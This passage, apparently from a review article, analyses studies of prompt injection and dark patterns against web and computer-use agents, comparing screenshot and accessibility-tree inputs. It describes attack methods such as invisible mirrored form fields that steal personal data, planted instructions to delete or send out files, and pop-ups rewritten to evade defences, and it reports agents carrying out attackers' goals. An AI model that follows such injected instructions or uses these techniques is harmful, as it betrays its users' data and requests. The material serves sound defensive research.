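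A high p-value doesn't show that two formats are equally safe. It can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. A 95% confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. With p₁ and n₁ for the tree alone and p₂ and n₂ for the tree with a screenshot, the usual approximation is:

```
difference     = p₂ − p₁ = 0.105 − 0.087 ≈ 0.018
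standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ) ≈ 0.041
interval       = 0.018 ± 1.96 × 0.041 ≈ −0.06 to +0.10
```

The screenshot could therefore have lowered the attack success rate by about 6 percentage points or raised it by about 10. From a starting rate of 8.7%, that fall would remove more than two thirds of the successful attacks, and that rise would more than double them. The ablation does rule out very large effects, such as the jump of tens of points that Wang and colleagues saw when they added a screenshot to the tree in their ad experiment with Claude models.

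With about 105 runs per condition, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the true rate from 9% to about 22%. Detecting a rise from 9% to 14% would take more than 600 runs per condition.

The interval is probably too narrow as well, because the formula treats every run as independent. The calendar has only three user tasks, and 3 × 35 messages gives 105 runs, so each task appears to account for about a third of them. If one task rarely leads the agent to the field with the payload, the attack will tend to fail in all the runs on that task. The model's randomness adds more noise. Korgul and colleagues give an example from this site in which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed an injection in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in another, with an identical set-up. On a sample of 120 tasks, three repetitions of the benchmark differed by less than 3% in attack success rate. The gap between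 the two formats was 1.8 points, about what a repeat with no change of format could produce.

The agent also completed only 12.5% of the user's tasks with the tree alone and 8.6% with the screenshot added. The same model completed 61% across all six sites without attacks. Korgul and colleagues don't say whether the lower figures come from runs with an attack, but the counts fit, since 13 of 104 is 12.5% and 9 of 105 is 8.6%. Either way, an agent that finishes about one calendar task in ten may often get stuck before it opens the event that holds the payload. That would lower the attack success rate in both conditions and make any difference between them harder to detect.

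The ablation had no screenshot-only condition. Both conditions included the accessibility tree, which listed the attacker's message, so the ablation tests whether adding a picture of the message makes a difference, not what happens when the text is removed. The paper's main text claims that the researchers compared screenshots, trees and full HTML, individually and in combination, and found "very small differences" in the results. But the appendix says they ruled out HTML because of its length, and it gives figures only for the two conditions with the tree.

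Changing a few words of the payload had a clearer effect than changing the format. In one calendar task and one food delivery task, Korgul and colleagues replaced generic phrases with words from the user's request, changing at most a fifth of the text. In the calendar task, successful attacks across six models rose from 7 to 39 of 210 runs (3.3% to 18.6%).

### Dark patterns with and without the picture

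The payloads in TRAP, Korgul and colleagues' benchmark, are text. Dark patterns often rely on layout as well, and in *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested whether they work without it. They built 600 tasks on generated websites, each with one dark pattern, such as an extra item already in the basket or a countdown that hurries the buyer, and collected 100 more from real sites. They counted a dark pattern as successful if the agent ended up with the outcome the pattern's designer wanted. On the generated sites, the patterns succeeded in about 60% to 79% of runs with six leading agents and in 31% of attempts by human participants.

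For the ablation, they gave GLM-4.5V, a model that reads text and images, three kinds of input.

| Input | User's task completed | Dark pattern worked | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree only | 41.7% | 45.0% | 26.7% |
| Coordinates of clickable elements only | 0.0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Screenshot with SoM | 46.7% | 65.0% | 11.7% |

Cuvin and colleagues suggest that the screenshot gave the model richer context, including the visual cues that some dark patterns exploit. The agent with only coordinates fell for dark patterns least often, but it completed none of the tasks, so its low rate doesn't show that it could resist them.

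The paper doesn't report how many tasks the ablation used. Every percentage in the table is a whole number of sixtieths (45.0% is 27 of 60, for example), which would be an unlikely coincidence if the ablation had used all 600 tasks. With 60 tasks per format, the 20-point gap between the tree and the marked screenshot has a 95% interval of about 3 to 37 points, so the evidence supports the direction of the gap fairly well but not its size.

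The table also allows a rough calculation of what the tree agent gained. The first and third rows add up to more than 100% because an agent can complete the user's task and fall for the dark pattern in the same run, for instance by buying the right flowers with an unwanted vase. If "failure" means that neither happened, which fits the second row, each run has one of three outcomes:

| Outcome, out of 60 tasks | Tree only | Screenshot with SoM |
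|---|---|---|
| Task completed, dark pattern avoided | 17 | 14 |
| Dark pattern worked | 27 | 39 |
| Neither | 16 | 7 |

With the accessibility tree, the dark pattern worked in 12 fewer tasks, but the agent failed nine more tasks and cleanly completed only three more. The two formats therefore performed almost equally well for a user who wants the right purchase and nothing else. Some of the failures may be runs in which the agent noticed the trap and got stuck trying to avoid it, but the study doesn't separate those from runs in which it got lost. The study also has no control runs for GLM-4.5V without dark patterns. Its main experiment did include such runs, and the leading agents completed nearly all of those tasks.

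### Why a visual design may lose force as text

The accessibility tree removes some of the visual cues that dark patterns use. One technique in the study makes the option the designer wants a large, bright button and leaves the alternative small and grey. In the tree, both options are lines of similar length with the role "button", so neither stands out. A pop-up that covers the page also no longer appears in front of other elements, as with the fake notice in the kettle shop.

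Other techniques carry over to the accessibility tree. A claim that 30 people are looking at a product is text, so it reads the same there. A pre-ticked box for premium delivery normally appears as a checkbox with the state "checked", which an agent can overlook just as it can in a screenshot. The ablation gives no results by type of dark pattern, so it can't confirm that the visual types caused the gap. As in the pop-up study, the SoM agent also had numbered tags, so the screenshot was not the only difference.

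The text of a dark pattern can also influence an agent after the visual element is gone. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the pop-up, but with a large reasoning budget, it later recalled the message as a possible sign of a worthwhile product and bought that air fryer. With a small budget, it treated the message as marketing and chose a different one.

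There is no obvious reason for a written instruction to become less effective when the screenshot is removed. It works through its words, and the accessibility tree passes those on complete, usually without the colours, frames and odd placement that might have made them look suspicious. An agent that treats the tree as a reliable description of the page might even be more likely to follow the instruction. This fits Zhang, Yu and Yang's pop-up study, in which emptying the pop-up's description in the tree lowered the click rate. However, removing the screenshot could also weaken the attack, because developers train models on written attacks and a model may recognise one more easily as text than as pixels. This would fit the study's result for a virus warning, which fooled the screenshot agent far more often than the SoM agent.

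### Adding the tree to a screenshot

The largest comparison supports the second possibility. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) planted instructions where ordinary users can post, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared documents. The user had asked the agent to follow advice from a page containing these instructions, for example on installing a program. The planted text told the agent that it must first do something harmful, such as deleting a file or sending its contents to the attacker. Each test began on the page with the planted text, so an agent could not appear safe because it had failed to find the page.

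The table shows how two rates changed when the accessibility tree was added to the screenshot. The attempt rate is the share of cases in which the agent tried to carry out the attacker's goal, as judged by a language model. The attack success rate is the share in which a program confirmed that the agent had achieved the goal. A case counted if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Agent | Attempt rate | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
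|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% → 48.8% | 41.4% → 33.0% | 96.8% → 96.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% → 46.5% | 39.3% → 33.5% | 98.2% → 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% → 79.2% | 66.2% → 54.2% | 80.0% → 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% → 58.7% | 31.2% → 16.4% | 77.2% → 66.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% → 53.8% | 42.9% → 38.7% | 96.2% → 84.4% |
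| OpenAI's Operator, safety checks off | 47.8% → 33.8% | 30.9% → 20.7% | – |
| OpenAI's Operator | 14.1% → 11.7% | 7.6% → 8.5% | 76.8% → 60.6% |

The attempt rate fell for every agent, and the attack success rate fell for all except Operator with its safety checks on, which hand some decisions back to the user. Liao and colleagues suggest that the text helped the agents recognise injections.

Comparing the two rates helps identify which of the three conditions for a successful attack changed. Exposure should have been similar because the payload was on the page from the start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted fewer attacks after the switch, but it completed about 68% of those it attempted, compared with 64% before, so it was just as able to do the damage once it had started. Its success on the user's tasks hardly changed, which makes a loss of competence an unlikely explanation. The results for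 Claude 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a loss of ability explains part of the drop in attack success. With the tree, it completed only 28% of its attempted attacks, down from 42%, and its success rate on the user's tasks fell by about 10 percentage points. Its developers may have trained it mainly on screenshots, in which case a long text listing could distract it.

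**The two conditions may not have used the same cases.** The screenshot figures fit a set of 834 cases, but the figures with the tree fit only 212 to 216. The benchmark has 864 cases in four equal variants of 216, which combine a general or specific request from the user with a payload written as code or as ordinary language. If the tree condition covered just one variant, the comparison also changed the mix of attacks. Liao and colleagues give screenshot results by variant, so it is possible to check how much this could matter:

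- For GPT-4o, the easiest variant to resist still had an attack success rate of about 64% with the screenshot alone, well above the 54.2% with the tree.
- The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had at least 25% in every variant, against 16.4% with the tree.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet had at least 37%, against 33.0% with the tree.
- For both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Operator with its checks off, the lowest variant was about as low as the figure with the tree, or lower.

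A change in the mix of cases could therefore explain the whole effect for three agents, but not for the other three whose rates fell. If the researchers instead drew a random quarter of the cases, the comparison is fair. The evidence that adding an accessibility tree to a screenshot makes agents less likely to follow written instructions is stronger than any evidence from the smaller ablations, but weaker than the table suggests.

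Adding the accessibility tree didn't make any agent safe. GPT-4o still attempted the attacker's goal in 79.2% of cases. Liao and colleagues do not report a tree-only condition, so their results cannot show whether the screenshot still contributed to these attempts.

### Input format changes competence too

Some studies measure how input format affects ordinary work but not attack rates. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa et al., 2026), which introduces a monitor for unsafe behaviour in computer-use agents, compares three formats on desktop tasks from the OS-Harm safety benchmark. GPT-5.2 completed 59.0% of its tasks with a screenshot, 59.0% with a screenshot and accessibility tree, and 56.4% with SoM. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 61.5%, 68.0% and 56.4%, respectively.

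A drop in competence this large can look like caution. Opus 4.5 behaved unsafely in 12% of runs when given a screenshot and the accessibility tree. If the switch to SoM cut harmful actions in the same proportion as completed tasks, the unsafe rate would fall to about 10%. Contreras and colleagues don't report unsafe rates by format, so the size of any real effect is unknown.

The differences in completion are uncertain. Five of the six percentages are consistent with a set of 39 tasks, where an 11.6-point gap would be fewer than five tasks. The sixth, 68.0%, is also the figure for Opus 4.5 in the main experiment and may come from a different set of runs. The tasks also contained prompt injections, so some agents may have failed because an attack diverted them.

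Other experiments found larger differences. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a paper on shortening accessibility trees, reports that the same kind of desktop agent completed 15.6% of tasks with a text tree and 7.0% with a screenshot. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on administrative work in healthcare, also found that trees generally produced better results than screenshots alone, especially when the agent had instructions for the web portal. But in Liao and colleagues' experiment, which added the tree to a screenshot, the tree lowered task completion. The experiments also differ in models, tasks and step limits. Structured input therefore has no fixed effect on competence that a researcher could subtract from an attack result.

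In a case from *A11y-Compressor*, a privacy consent window covered a flight booking page. The screenshot agent recognised the window but clicked in the wrong place. The agent with the accessibility tree did not realise that the window was blocking the page and kept trying to use the controls behind it. If the window had been an attacker's pop-up, these mistakes would have counted as resistance, though neither agent would have finished the booking.

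Greater competence can also raise the attack success rate, perhaps because a weak model doesn't always get as far as the checkout. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of the Qwen2.5-VL model with the same kind of input. The smallest completed 11.7% of tasks, and the dark pattern worked in 43.8% according to their results table (the main text gives 38.5%). The largest completed 38.6%, and the dark pattern worked in 73.7%.

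The relationship does not always hold across models. In Korgul and colleagues' main results, GPT-5 completed 89% of the user's tasks and had the lowest attack success rate, at 13%. Llama 4 Maverick completed 22% and had an attack success rate of 17%. These similar rates probably have different causes, and dividing each by task success would not correct for this fairly, because models differ in caution as well as ability. It is more useful to report the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task and avoids the attack, since an agent that fails at everything then scores zero.

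### Training against attacks in both formats

Agents that learn to distrust injected content in one format may still accept it in the other. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, reports that when a model combines several sensors, training it to resist attacks on one channel can make it weaker against attacks on another. This finding concerns perception systems and has not been shown for agents that read screens and trees, but it is a reason to include both formats in training.

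For *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), a study of phone agents, researchers put the same kind of misleading content in both the screen image and the interface text, and trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to answer correctly anyway. They trained on 80% of 840 tasks and tested on the rest. Under attack, the original model succeeded in 22.98% of tests, a model fine-tuned on clean examples in 24.88%, and the model trained on attacks in 30%.

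Without attacks, the model trained on attacks succeeded in 50.79% of tests, so an attack still lowered its success rate by about 21 percentage points. The original model's rate fell by only 9.36 points, but it started from a lower rate. Training mostly improved the model's ordinary competence, and only part of the gain carried over to screens with an attack. The experiment didn't include a model trained on one channel alone, so it can't show whether training on both was better than training on either.

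Fixed payloads are a limitation of this training and of every ablation in this section. Researchers hold the attack constant to isolate the effect of format, but an attacker who knows that an agent reads the tree can tailor the injection to it. The jump from 3.3% to 18.6% after light rewording in the calendar tasks suggests how much this could help the attacker. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) reports that injections optimised against a trained model got past StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two published defences trained on fixed attacks. Newer methods, including ARLAS, DMAST and CoER, therefore train an attacker together with the agent. *AdvSim2Real* also varies the training tasks, because an agent stops learning from a task once it has solved it. Against Kimi-K3, a model not used in training, this raised completion from 23.00% to 30.72%, which still leaves more than two thirds of the tasks unfinished.

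## How do screen-only agents compare with agents that read page structure?

When researchers tested complete agents of both kinds against similar attacks, neither kind was reliably safer. In one large benchmark, agents that read page structure did much worse on three sites and about as well or better on two others. In a 2026 benchmark, which kind did better depended on the model. These agents differ in their tools, permissions and defences as well as in their input, so any gap between them has several possible causes.

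### Browser-use and computer-use agents on VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. It tests visual prompt injection (VPI), in which planted instructions appear on the screen. The instructions appeared in pop-ups on the first three sites and in ordinary messages or emails on the other two. They told the agent to do something the user had not asked for, such as uploading a private file. The text was in both the rendered page and its HTML, so either kind of agent could read it.

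The computer-use agents ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's framework and received screenshots. The browser-use agents ran six models in Browser Use, an open-source framework. Cao and colleagues say only that these agents work through the graphical interface and visual perception, but Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, who later used the same framework, describe its input as a screenshot plus a numbered list of the page's interactive elements. One of the six models, DeepSeek-V3, accepts only text, so its agent presumably worked without the screenshot.

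The table gives the share of runs in which the agent attempted the attacker's task and, in brackets, the share in which it completed the task. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. On 100 logs that people also labelled, the vote matched the human labels on attempts in 98% of cases and on completion in 95%.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
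| Computer-use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.6% (4.4%) | 17.8% (12.2%) | 1.1% (0.0%) | 53.9% (51.3%) | 46.2% (44.9%) |
| Computer-use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% (31.7%) | 59.4% (36.7%) | 19.4% (16.7%) | 59.0% (46.2%) | 38.5% (37.2%) |
| Browser-use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% (100%) | 100% (98.3%) | 100% (96.5%) | 23.3% (16.7%) | 41.7% (36.7%) |
| Browser-use, GPT-5 | 100% (96.5%) | 100% (84.2%) | 100% (96.5%) | 80.0% (76.7%) | 56.7% (50.0%) |
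| Browser-use, DeepSeek-V3 | 100% (79.0%) | 100% (75.4%) | 100% (82.5%) | 80.0% (70.0%) | 56.7% (41.7%) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model that ran in both frameworks. On the three pop-up sites, the browser-use version tried to carry out the injected instructions in every run, and the computer-use version did so in 19% to 59% of runs. On Messenger, the computer-use version did so more often (23 of 39 runs, against 7 of 30 for browser-use), and on email the two were about equal. The Messenger result rests on few runs, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that page structure makes an agent easier to fool.

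The two versions also faced different attacks. Cao and colleagues tested computer-use agents on 219 cases and browser-use agents on a separate set of 87. The computer-use agents had a file system and a command line, so their attackers tried to get them to upload or delete local files. In 18 of the 60 Amazon cases, the payload included an instruction to fetch outside instructions or a script and carry them out. The browser-use agents had no such access, and their attackers used pop-ups to get them to fill in a form with information from a Google Drive file. A model may well refuse to run a script more often than it refuses to fill in a form.

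Cao and colleagues credit the computer-use agents' lower rates to Anthropic's defences, namely training against injected instructions and an extra protective layer in the framework. The training is part of the model, so the browser-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have had at least some of its benefit. The extra layer could explain the results on the pop-up sites, but if so, it did little on Messenger.

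The large gap between the two versions of Claude may also come from how Cao and colleagues built the pages. It appears only on the Amazon, Booking and BBC pages, which were screenshots of the real sites with a pop-up placed on top. The Messenger and email pages were working replicas. An agent that reads the DOM gets almost no text from a screenshot, so the pop-up may have been nearly the only content it received, while the computer-use agent saw a full page with a box on it. Cao and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the same three sites are also the only ones with pop-ups, so the data can't separate the effect of the screenshots from the effect of the pop-ups.

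A small side experiment suggests that screenshots alone offer little protection. UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to operate interfaces from screenshots, attempted the attack in 78.95% of Amazon cases and 70% of Messenger cases. These rates would correspond to 15 of 19 and 7 of 10 cases if the experiment used the browser-use sets for those sites. The model completed none of the attacks because it wasn't capable enough to carry out the steps.

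The user's request had a larger effect than many differences between agents. With the same pages and input format, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a browser-use agent, attempted the attack in 96.67% of email runs when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.67% when the user wanted a summary. An instruction to send something fits naturally into the task of replying to emails.

### Adapted models and purpose-built agents

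RedTeamCUA, Liao and colleagues' benchmark of instructions planted in forum posts, chats and shared files, also compares two kinds of agent. Adapted agents are general models (GPT-4o and the base versions of Claude) that write short Python scripts to move the mouse and type. Purpose-built agents are OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use versions of Claude, which their developers trained or equipped for graphical interfaces.

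Both kinds of agent received only screenshots by default. The standing instructions for the adapted agents describe the input as an image and tell the model to estimate coordinates from it. The main results therefore compare two kinds of screenshot agent. Only the ablation in the previous section added an accessibility tree.

With the same input, purpose-built agents were not consistently safer than adapted ones. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher attack success rate (ASR) than the base model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the purpose-built version's ASR was about ten percentage points lower than the base model's, but it attempted the attacker's goal about ten points more often. The limit of ten steps per run may be part of the reason, because a purpose-built agent uses a step for every click, while an adapted agent can put several actions into one script.

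Operator's attack success rate was much lower largely because it checked with the user. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if Operator raised a safety warning or asked for permission while carrying it out. When they simulated a user who approves everything, the rate was about four times as high.

A separate test in the same paper changed only the page format, but it tested detectors rather than agents. Liao and colleagues took the 50 cases with the highest attack success rates and used a method called PromptArmor to ask language models whether each page contained an injection. Each model saw the pages once as accessibility trees and once as screenshots.

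| Model used as detector | Injections detected in the tree | Injections detected in the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 10% | 10% |

As a detector, GPT-4o recognised the injections more often in screenshots than in trees, while GPT-4.1 recognised them more often as text. GPT-4o's result complicates the suggestion by Liao and colleagues that a tree helps agents recognise injections. As an agent, GPT-4o attempted fewer attacks when it had the tree. Both results can be right, because adding a tree to a screenshot differs from replacing the screenshot with a tree, but they make a general advantage for text less likely.

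The researchers also ran the same 50 cases on a tree-only agent, Meta SecAlign 70B, a text-only model that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. It attempted the attack in 52% of cases and completed it in 32%. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used screenshots, and in 94% against Operator without its checks. The choice of cases favours SecAlign, whatever the effect of its input, because the researchers had picked those on which the screenshot agents had done worst. SecAlign also completed only 68% of the users' tasks when there was no attack.

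### Do the older rates hold in 2026?

A later version of the RedTeamCUA paper also tests newer Claude models on the same 50 high-risk cases, starting from the beginning of the task instead of on the page with the payload. As far as the paper states, all of these models worked from screenshots. Liao and colleagues read every run and recorded how it ended.

| Computer-use agent | Attack succeeded | Agent never reached the payload | Agent detected the injection |
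|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 25 |

The attack success rate is 50% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to navigate far enough to do any harm. Opus 4.6, released in 2026, reached the payload every time and recognised it in half of the cases. The rate rose up to Opus 4.5 as navigation improved, then fell as recognition improved. These are the hardest cases in the benchmark, so the 50% does not estimate the rate on ordinary attacks.

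Anthropic's own figures show a much steeper fall. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, which gives an attack success rate for browser injections of 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. The "Best-of-N" test gave the attacker several attempts at each scenario. Saban does not report whether the agents saw screenshots, trees or both, or whether any payloads were hidden, so the figures can't be used to compare input formats.

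Saban also ran an independent test called CUA-HandCrafted. It has 24 multi-step tasks on eight mock websites, such as a bank and a staff portal. Saban wrote its 56 attack templates by hand from descriptions in earlier papers, including fake pop-ups, hidden text, altered labels and helpful-looking notices. All agents received both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. Of the 793 runs, 564 were single-step tests of older models. The newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are the ones relevant to 2026, and they followed none of the attacks in 140 multi-step runs.

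The figure of zero successful attacks excludes a bank task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. Saban removed all the runs on that task. The full set of 158 runs included two successful attacks, both on that task, and in both the agent stopped work early after the attack.

Several features of the test make the zero result more convincing. In one set of runs, Sonnet 4.6 received system prompts ranging from a strict warning about untrusted page content to an instruction to follow any notices on the page. The attacks failed even with that instruction, so the resistance did not depend on a protective prompt. The software cut off the accessibility tree after 4,000 characters, which could have removed payloads near the end of the page, so Saban placed 40 attacks at the start of the DOM. These failed too. The method could also detect successful attacks, since false notices that a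 task was complete had stopped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o in some single-step runs.

### How much a zero can rule out

No successes in 140 runs does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance becomes very small:

```
two-sided 95% interval:  (1 − p)^140 = 0.025   →   p ≈ 2.6%
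one-sided 95% bound:     (1 − p)^140 = 0.05    →   p ≈ 2.1%
```

Saban reports the first figure. If the true rate were 2.6%, an agent visiting 50 hostile pages would follow at least one payload about 73% of the time. Including the bank task raises the upper bound to about 4.5%.

The bound is much looser for individual types of attack. Attacks modelled on the best-known earlier papers were used in only 40 runs, on two tasks. The agents could do the user's task in 28 of those runs. No attack succeeded in those 28, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent draws from one population of attacks, but they share a few tasks and one author's writing style.

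Saban found an attack success rate of zero, while earlier studies found rates of 42% to 98%. He attributes the difference mainly to the use of attack text optimised by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in earlier work. This explains some of the highest rates, but not all. Liao and colleagues' fixed, hand-designed template still worked on Opus 4.6 in half of the hard cases. CUA-HandCrafted has no equivalent template.

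He tested the explanation only on a small scale. A program added random strings of text to the attacks and kept any that improved the result, with at most five tries per combination of task and attack. None of the 100 runs succeeded. The program's only feedback was whether the agent had followed the injection, and since that never happened, its guesses were unguided.

The newer models were not immune in two other tests in Saban's paper. When he reran 50 of VPI-Bench's attacks on them, the agents tried to carry out the attack in 1 of 30 pop-up cases but in 5 of 20 cases where the payload was part of the page's content, mostly by navigating to the attacker's site. He also tested the same two models as coding agents, planting malicious instructions in the files that tell the agent how to do a task. The most effective attack worked in 40 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 with GPT-5.4.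 The payload was text in both settings, so the models' resistance on web pages did not come from a general ability to recognize written attacks.

### Pop-ups written to get past a defence

The 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, which used routine-looking pop-ups that hid the attacker's purpose, suggests the opposite. Besides the undefended agents described earlier, the researchers tested defences that had done well against VPI-Bench's explicit pop-ups. In an adaptive version of the attack, a language model rewrote the pop-up's text and background for up to ten rounds, based on the defence's responses.

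Among the defences, WARD is a small model that classifies pages as malicious or harmless. SnapGuard checks screenshots for suspicious image statistics and wording. DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's request. In-Context Defense adds examples of cautious reasoning to the agent's prompt. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's goal.

| Defence | Agent's input | VPI-Bench pop-ups | New pop-ups, fixed | New pop-ups, adaptive |
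|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Screenshot | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
| None | Screenshot and element list | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| WARD (2B) | Screenshot | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| WARD (2B) | Screenshot and element list | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and element list | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | Screenshot | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
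| DeAction | Screenshot and element list | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot and element list | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

WARD blocked every VPI-Bench attack in the table but almost none of the new ones, even before any rewriting. A notice that asks the visitor to sign in again contains few cues for a defence that has learnt to spot openly malicious instructions.

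The two kinds of agent can't be compared directly in the VPI-Bench column because their results were measured differently. For the screenshot agent, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues counted how often the first click landed on a download button, on 52 pages. For the agent with the element list, they counted completed attacks over 171 runs, many of which required the agent to upload a file and then delete or edit it. That agent attempted the attack in 98.8% of runs but rarely managed the deletion or edit, which is why its completion rate was 35.1%. The other two columns use the same measure for both kinds of agent.

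Some differences between the agents come from the set-up. SnapGuard stopped many attacks on the agent with the element list because that agent's screenshots had plain borders, which the detector treated as suspicious. DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with that agent, compared with 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent. Retraining WARD on the new pop-ups cut successful attacks to zero, but WARD then flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups with the element-list agent and 38.9% with the screenshot agent.

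Zhang, Zhong and colleagues optimised the attacks against agents that ran Qwen3-VL-8B, then tested the successful pages unchanged on two other models. The figures are averages across the defences.

| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and element list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 92.2% | 84.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 83.9% | 94.7% |

Gemma was easier to fool when it had only the screenshot, while Muse was easier to fool when it also had the list. Muse's lower rate with only the screenshot came mainly from a single pop-up that offered a browser extension. Muse usually responded to it by pressing a key instead of clicking the button, so part of its apparent resistance came from how it operated the interface. The two columns also contain slightly different sets of pages, because the researchers transferred only those that had worked on Qwen.

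These models are far smaller than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues did not test the adaptive pop-ups on the larger ones. Their results therefore do not contradict Saban's zero, but they show that a defence's success against old pop-ups predicts little about its success against new ones. Neither 2026 study varied only the input. Saban gave every agent the same two inputs, and the two agents in the adaptive benchmark were given different page layouts as well as different inputs. The ablation by Liao and colleagues comes closer to a controlled comparison, but it used models from 2024 and 2025.

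## Can text that no person sees reach an agent through the page structure?

Yes. In three studies from 2024 and 2025, agents that read HTML or the accessibility tree followed instructions placed in parts of a web page that the browser does not display. In the most successful set-ups, they did so in 70% to nearly 100% of trials. The payload was usually visible in the comparisons so far, so the input format mainly affected how an agent read it, but with hidden text the format determines whether the agent receives the payload at all. However, hiding text usually takes more control over a page than an attacker gets by posting a comment or buying an advertisement, which limits who could carry out such an attack.

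### An invisible field beside the real one

Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA* (short for "environmental injection attack"), tried to make a web agent type its user's personal details into a field that nobody could see. Zeyi Liao, the first author, later led the work on the RedTeamCUA benchmark. The target was SeeAct, a web agent that chooses each action in two stages:

```
stage 1:  description = model(screenshot, task, earlier actions)
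stage 2:  element, operation, value
            = model(screenshot, HTML, description, task, earlier actions)
```

In the first stage, the model looks at the screenshot and describes its next action, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. In the second stage, it receives the page's elements as text and picks the one that fits the description. The HTML therefore has no influence until the second stage.

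The attack adds one extra field to the page, with a short line of guidance presenting it as the right place for a detail such as the recipient's name. Liao and colleagues built this field in two ways. Form injection adds a new form, with the guidance either in the form's text or in an `aria-label` attribute. Mirror injection copies the real field, including its style and naming, and puts the guidance in an attribute of the copy.

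The injected field has adjustable opacity and position. Opacity runs from 0 (invisible, the default) to 1 (fully visible). The field can sit above or below the genuine one in the DOM, from directly next to it to the top or bottom of the page. One second after the agent stops typing, a script sends the text to the attacker and deletes the field. The agent can then fill in the genuine field and carry on.

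Liao and colleagues tested SeeAct on 177 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. At each step the agent had to enter a personal detail on a saved copy of the page, with the earlier steps already done. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the injected field and typed a value almost identical to the correct one. The table gives the results at zero opacity, and its three middle columns are averages over eight positions.

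| Model | Steps correct without an attack | Form, guidance in text | Form, guidance in `aria-label` | Copied field | Best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 45% | 44% | 38% | 70% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 72B | 55% | 35% | 22% | 18% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 10% | 11% | 6% | 5% | 16% |

The 70% came from a copied field directly above the genuine one. GPT-4V got only 78% of steps right without an attack, so the copy diverted about nine in ten of the steps it would otherwise have done correctly, if all the thefts fell on those steps. The same copy worked in 25% of steps when it was directly below the genuine field and in 4% when it was at the bottom of the page. Liao and colleagues think the model tends to choose the first suitable element it reads. On average, forms worked better than the copied field with all three models, and they found forms more consistent across positions.

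Attempts to steal data succeeded more often against the more capable models, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that greater capability makes models more vulnerable. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the 7-billion-parameter model could rarely fill in a field correctly on an ordinary page, and this lack of ability probably protected it, as with the smallest Qwen model and dark patterns.

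### Where to type and what to type

Liao and colleagues also tried to steal the user's whole request, which might contain travel dates, a destination and an email address. They changed the guidance to ask the agent to type out its task, under the pretext of an identity check. At zero opacity, the attack success rate was 0% in every position with all three models.

The two-stage design explains why. The agent sometimes chose the injected field but typed the ordinary value into it, because the first stage had already settled that value from a screenshot in which nothing looked unusual. The second stage mostly followed the description it was given. Hidden text could steal one detail by changing where the agent typed it, but it didn't change the value itself.

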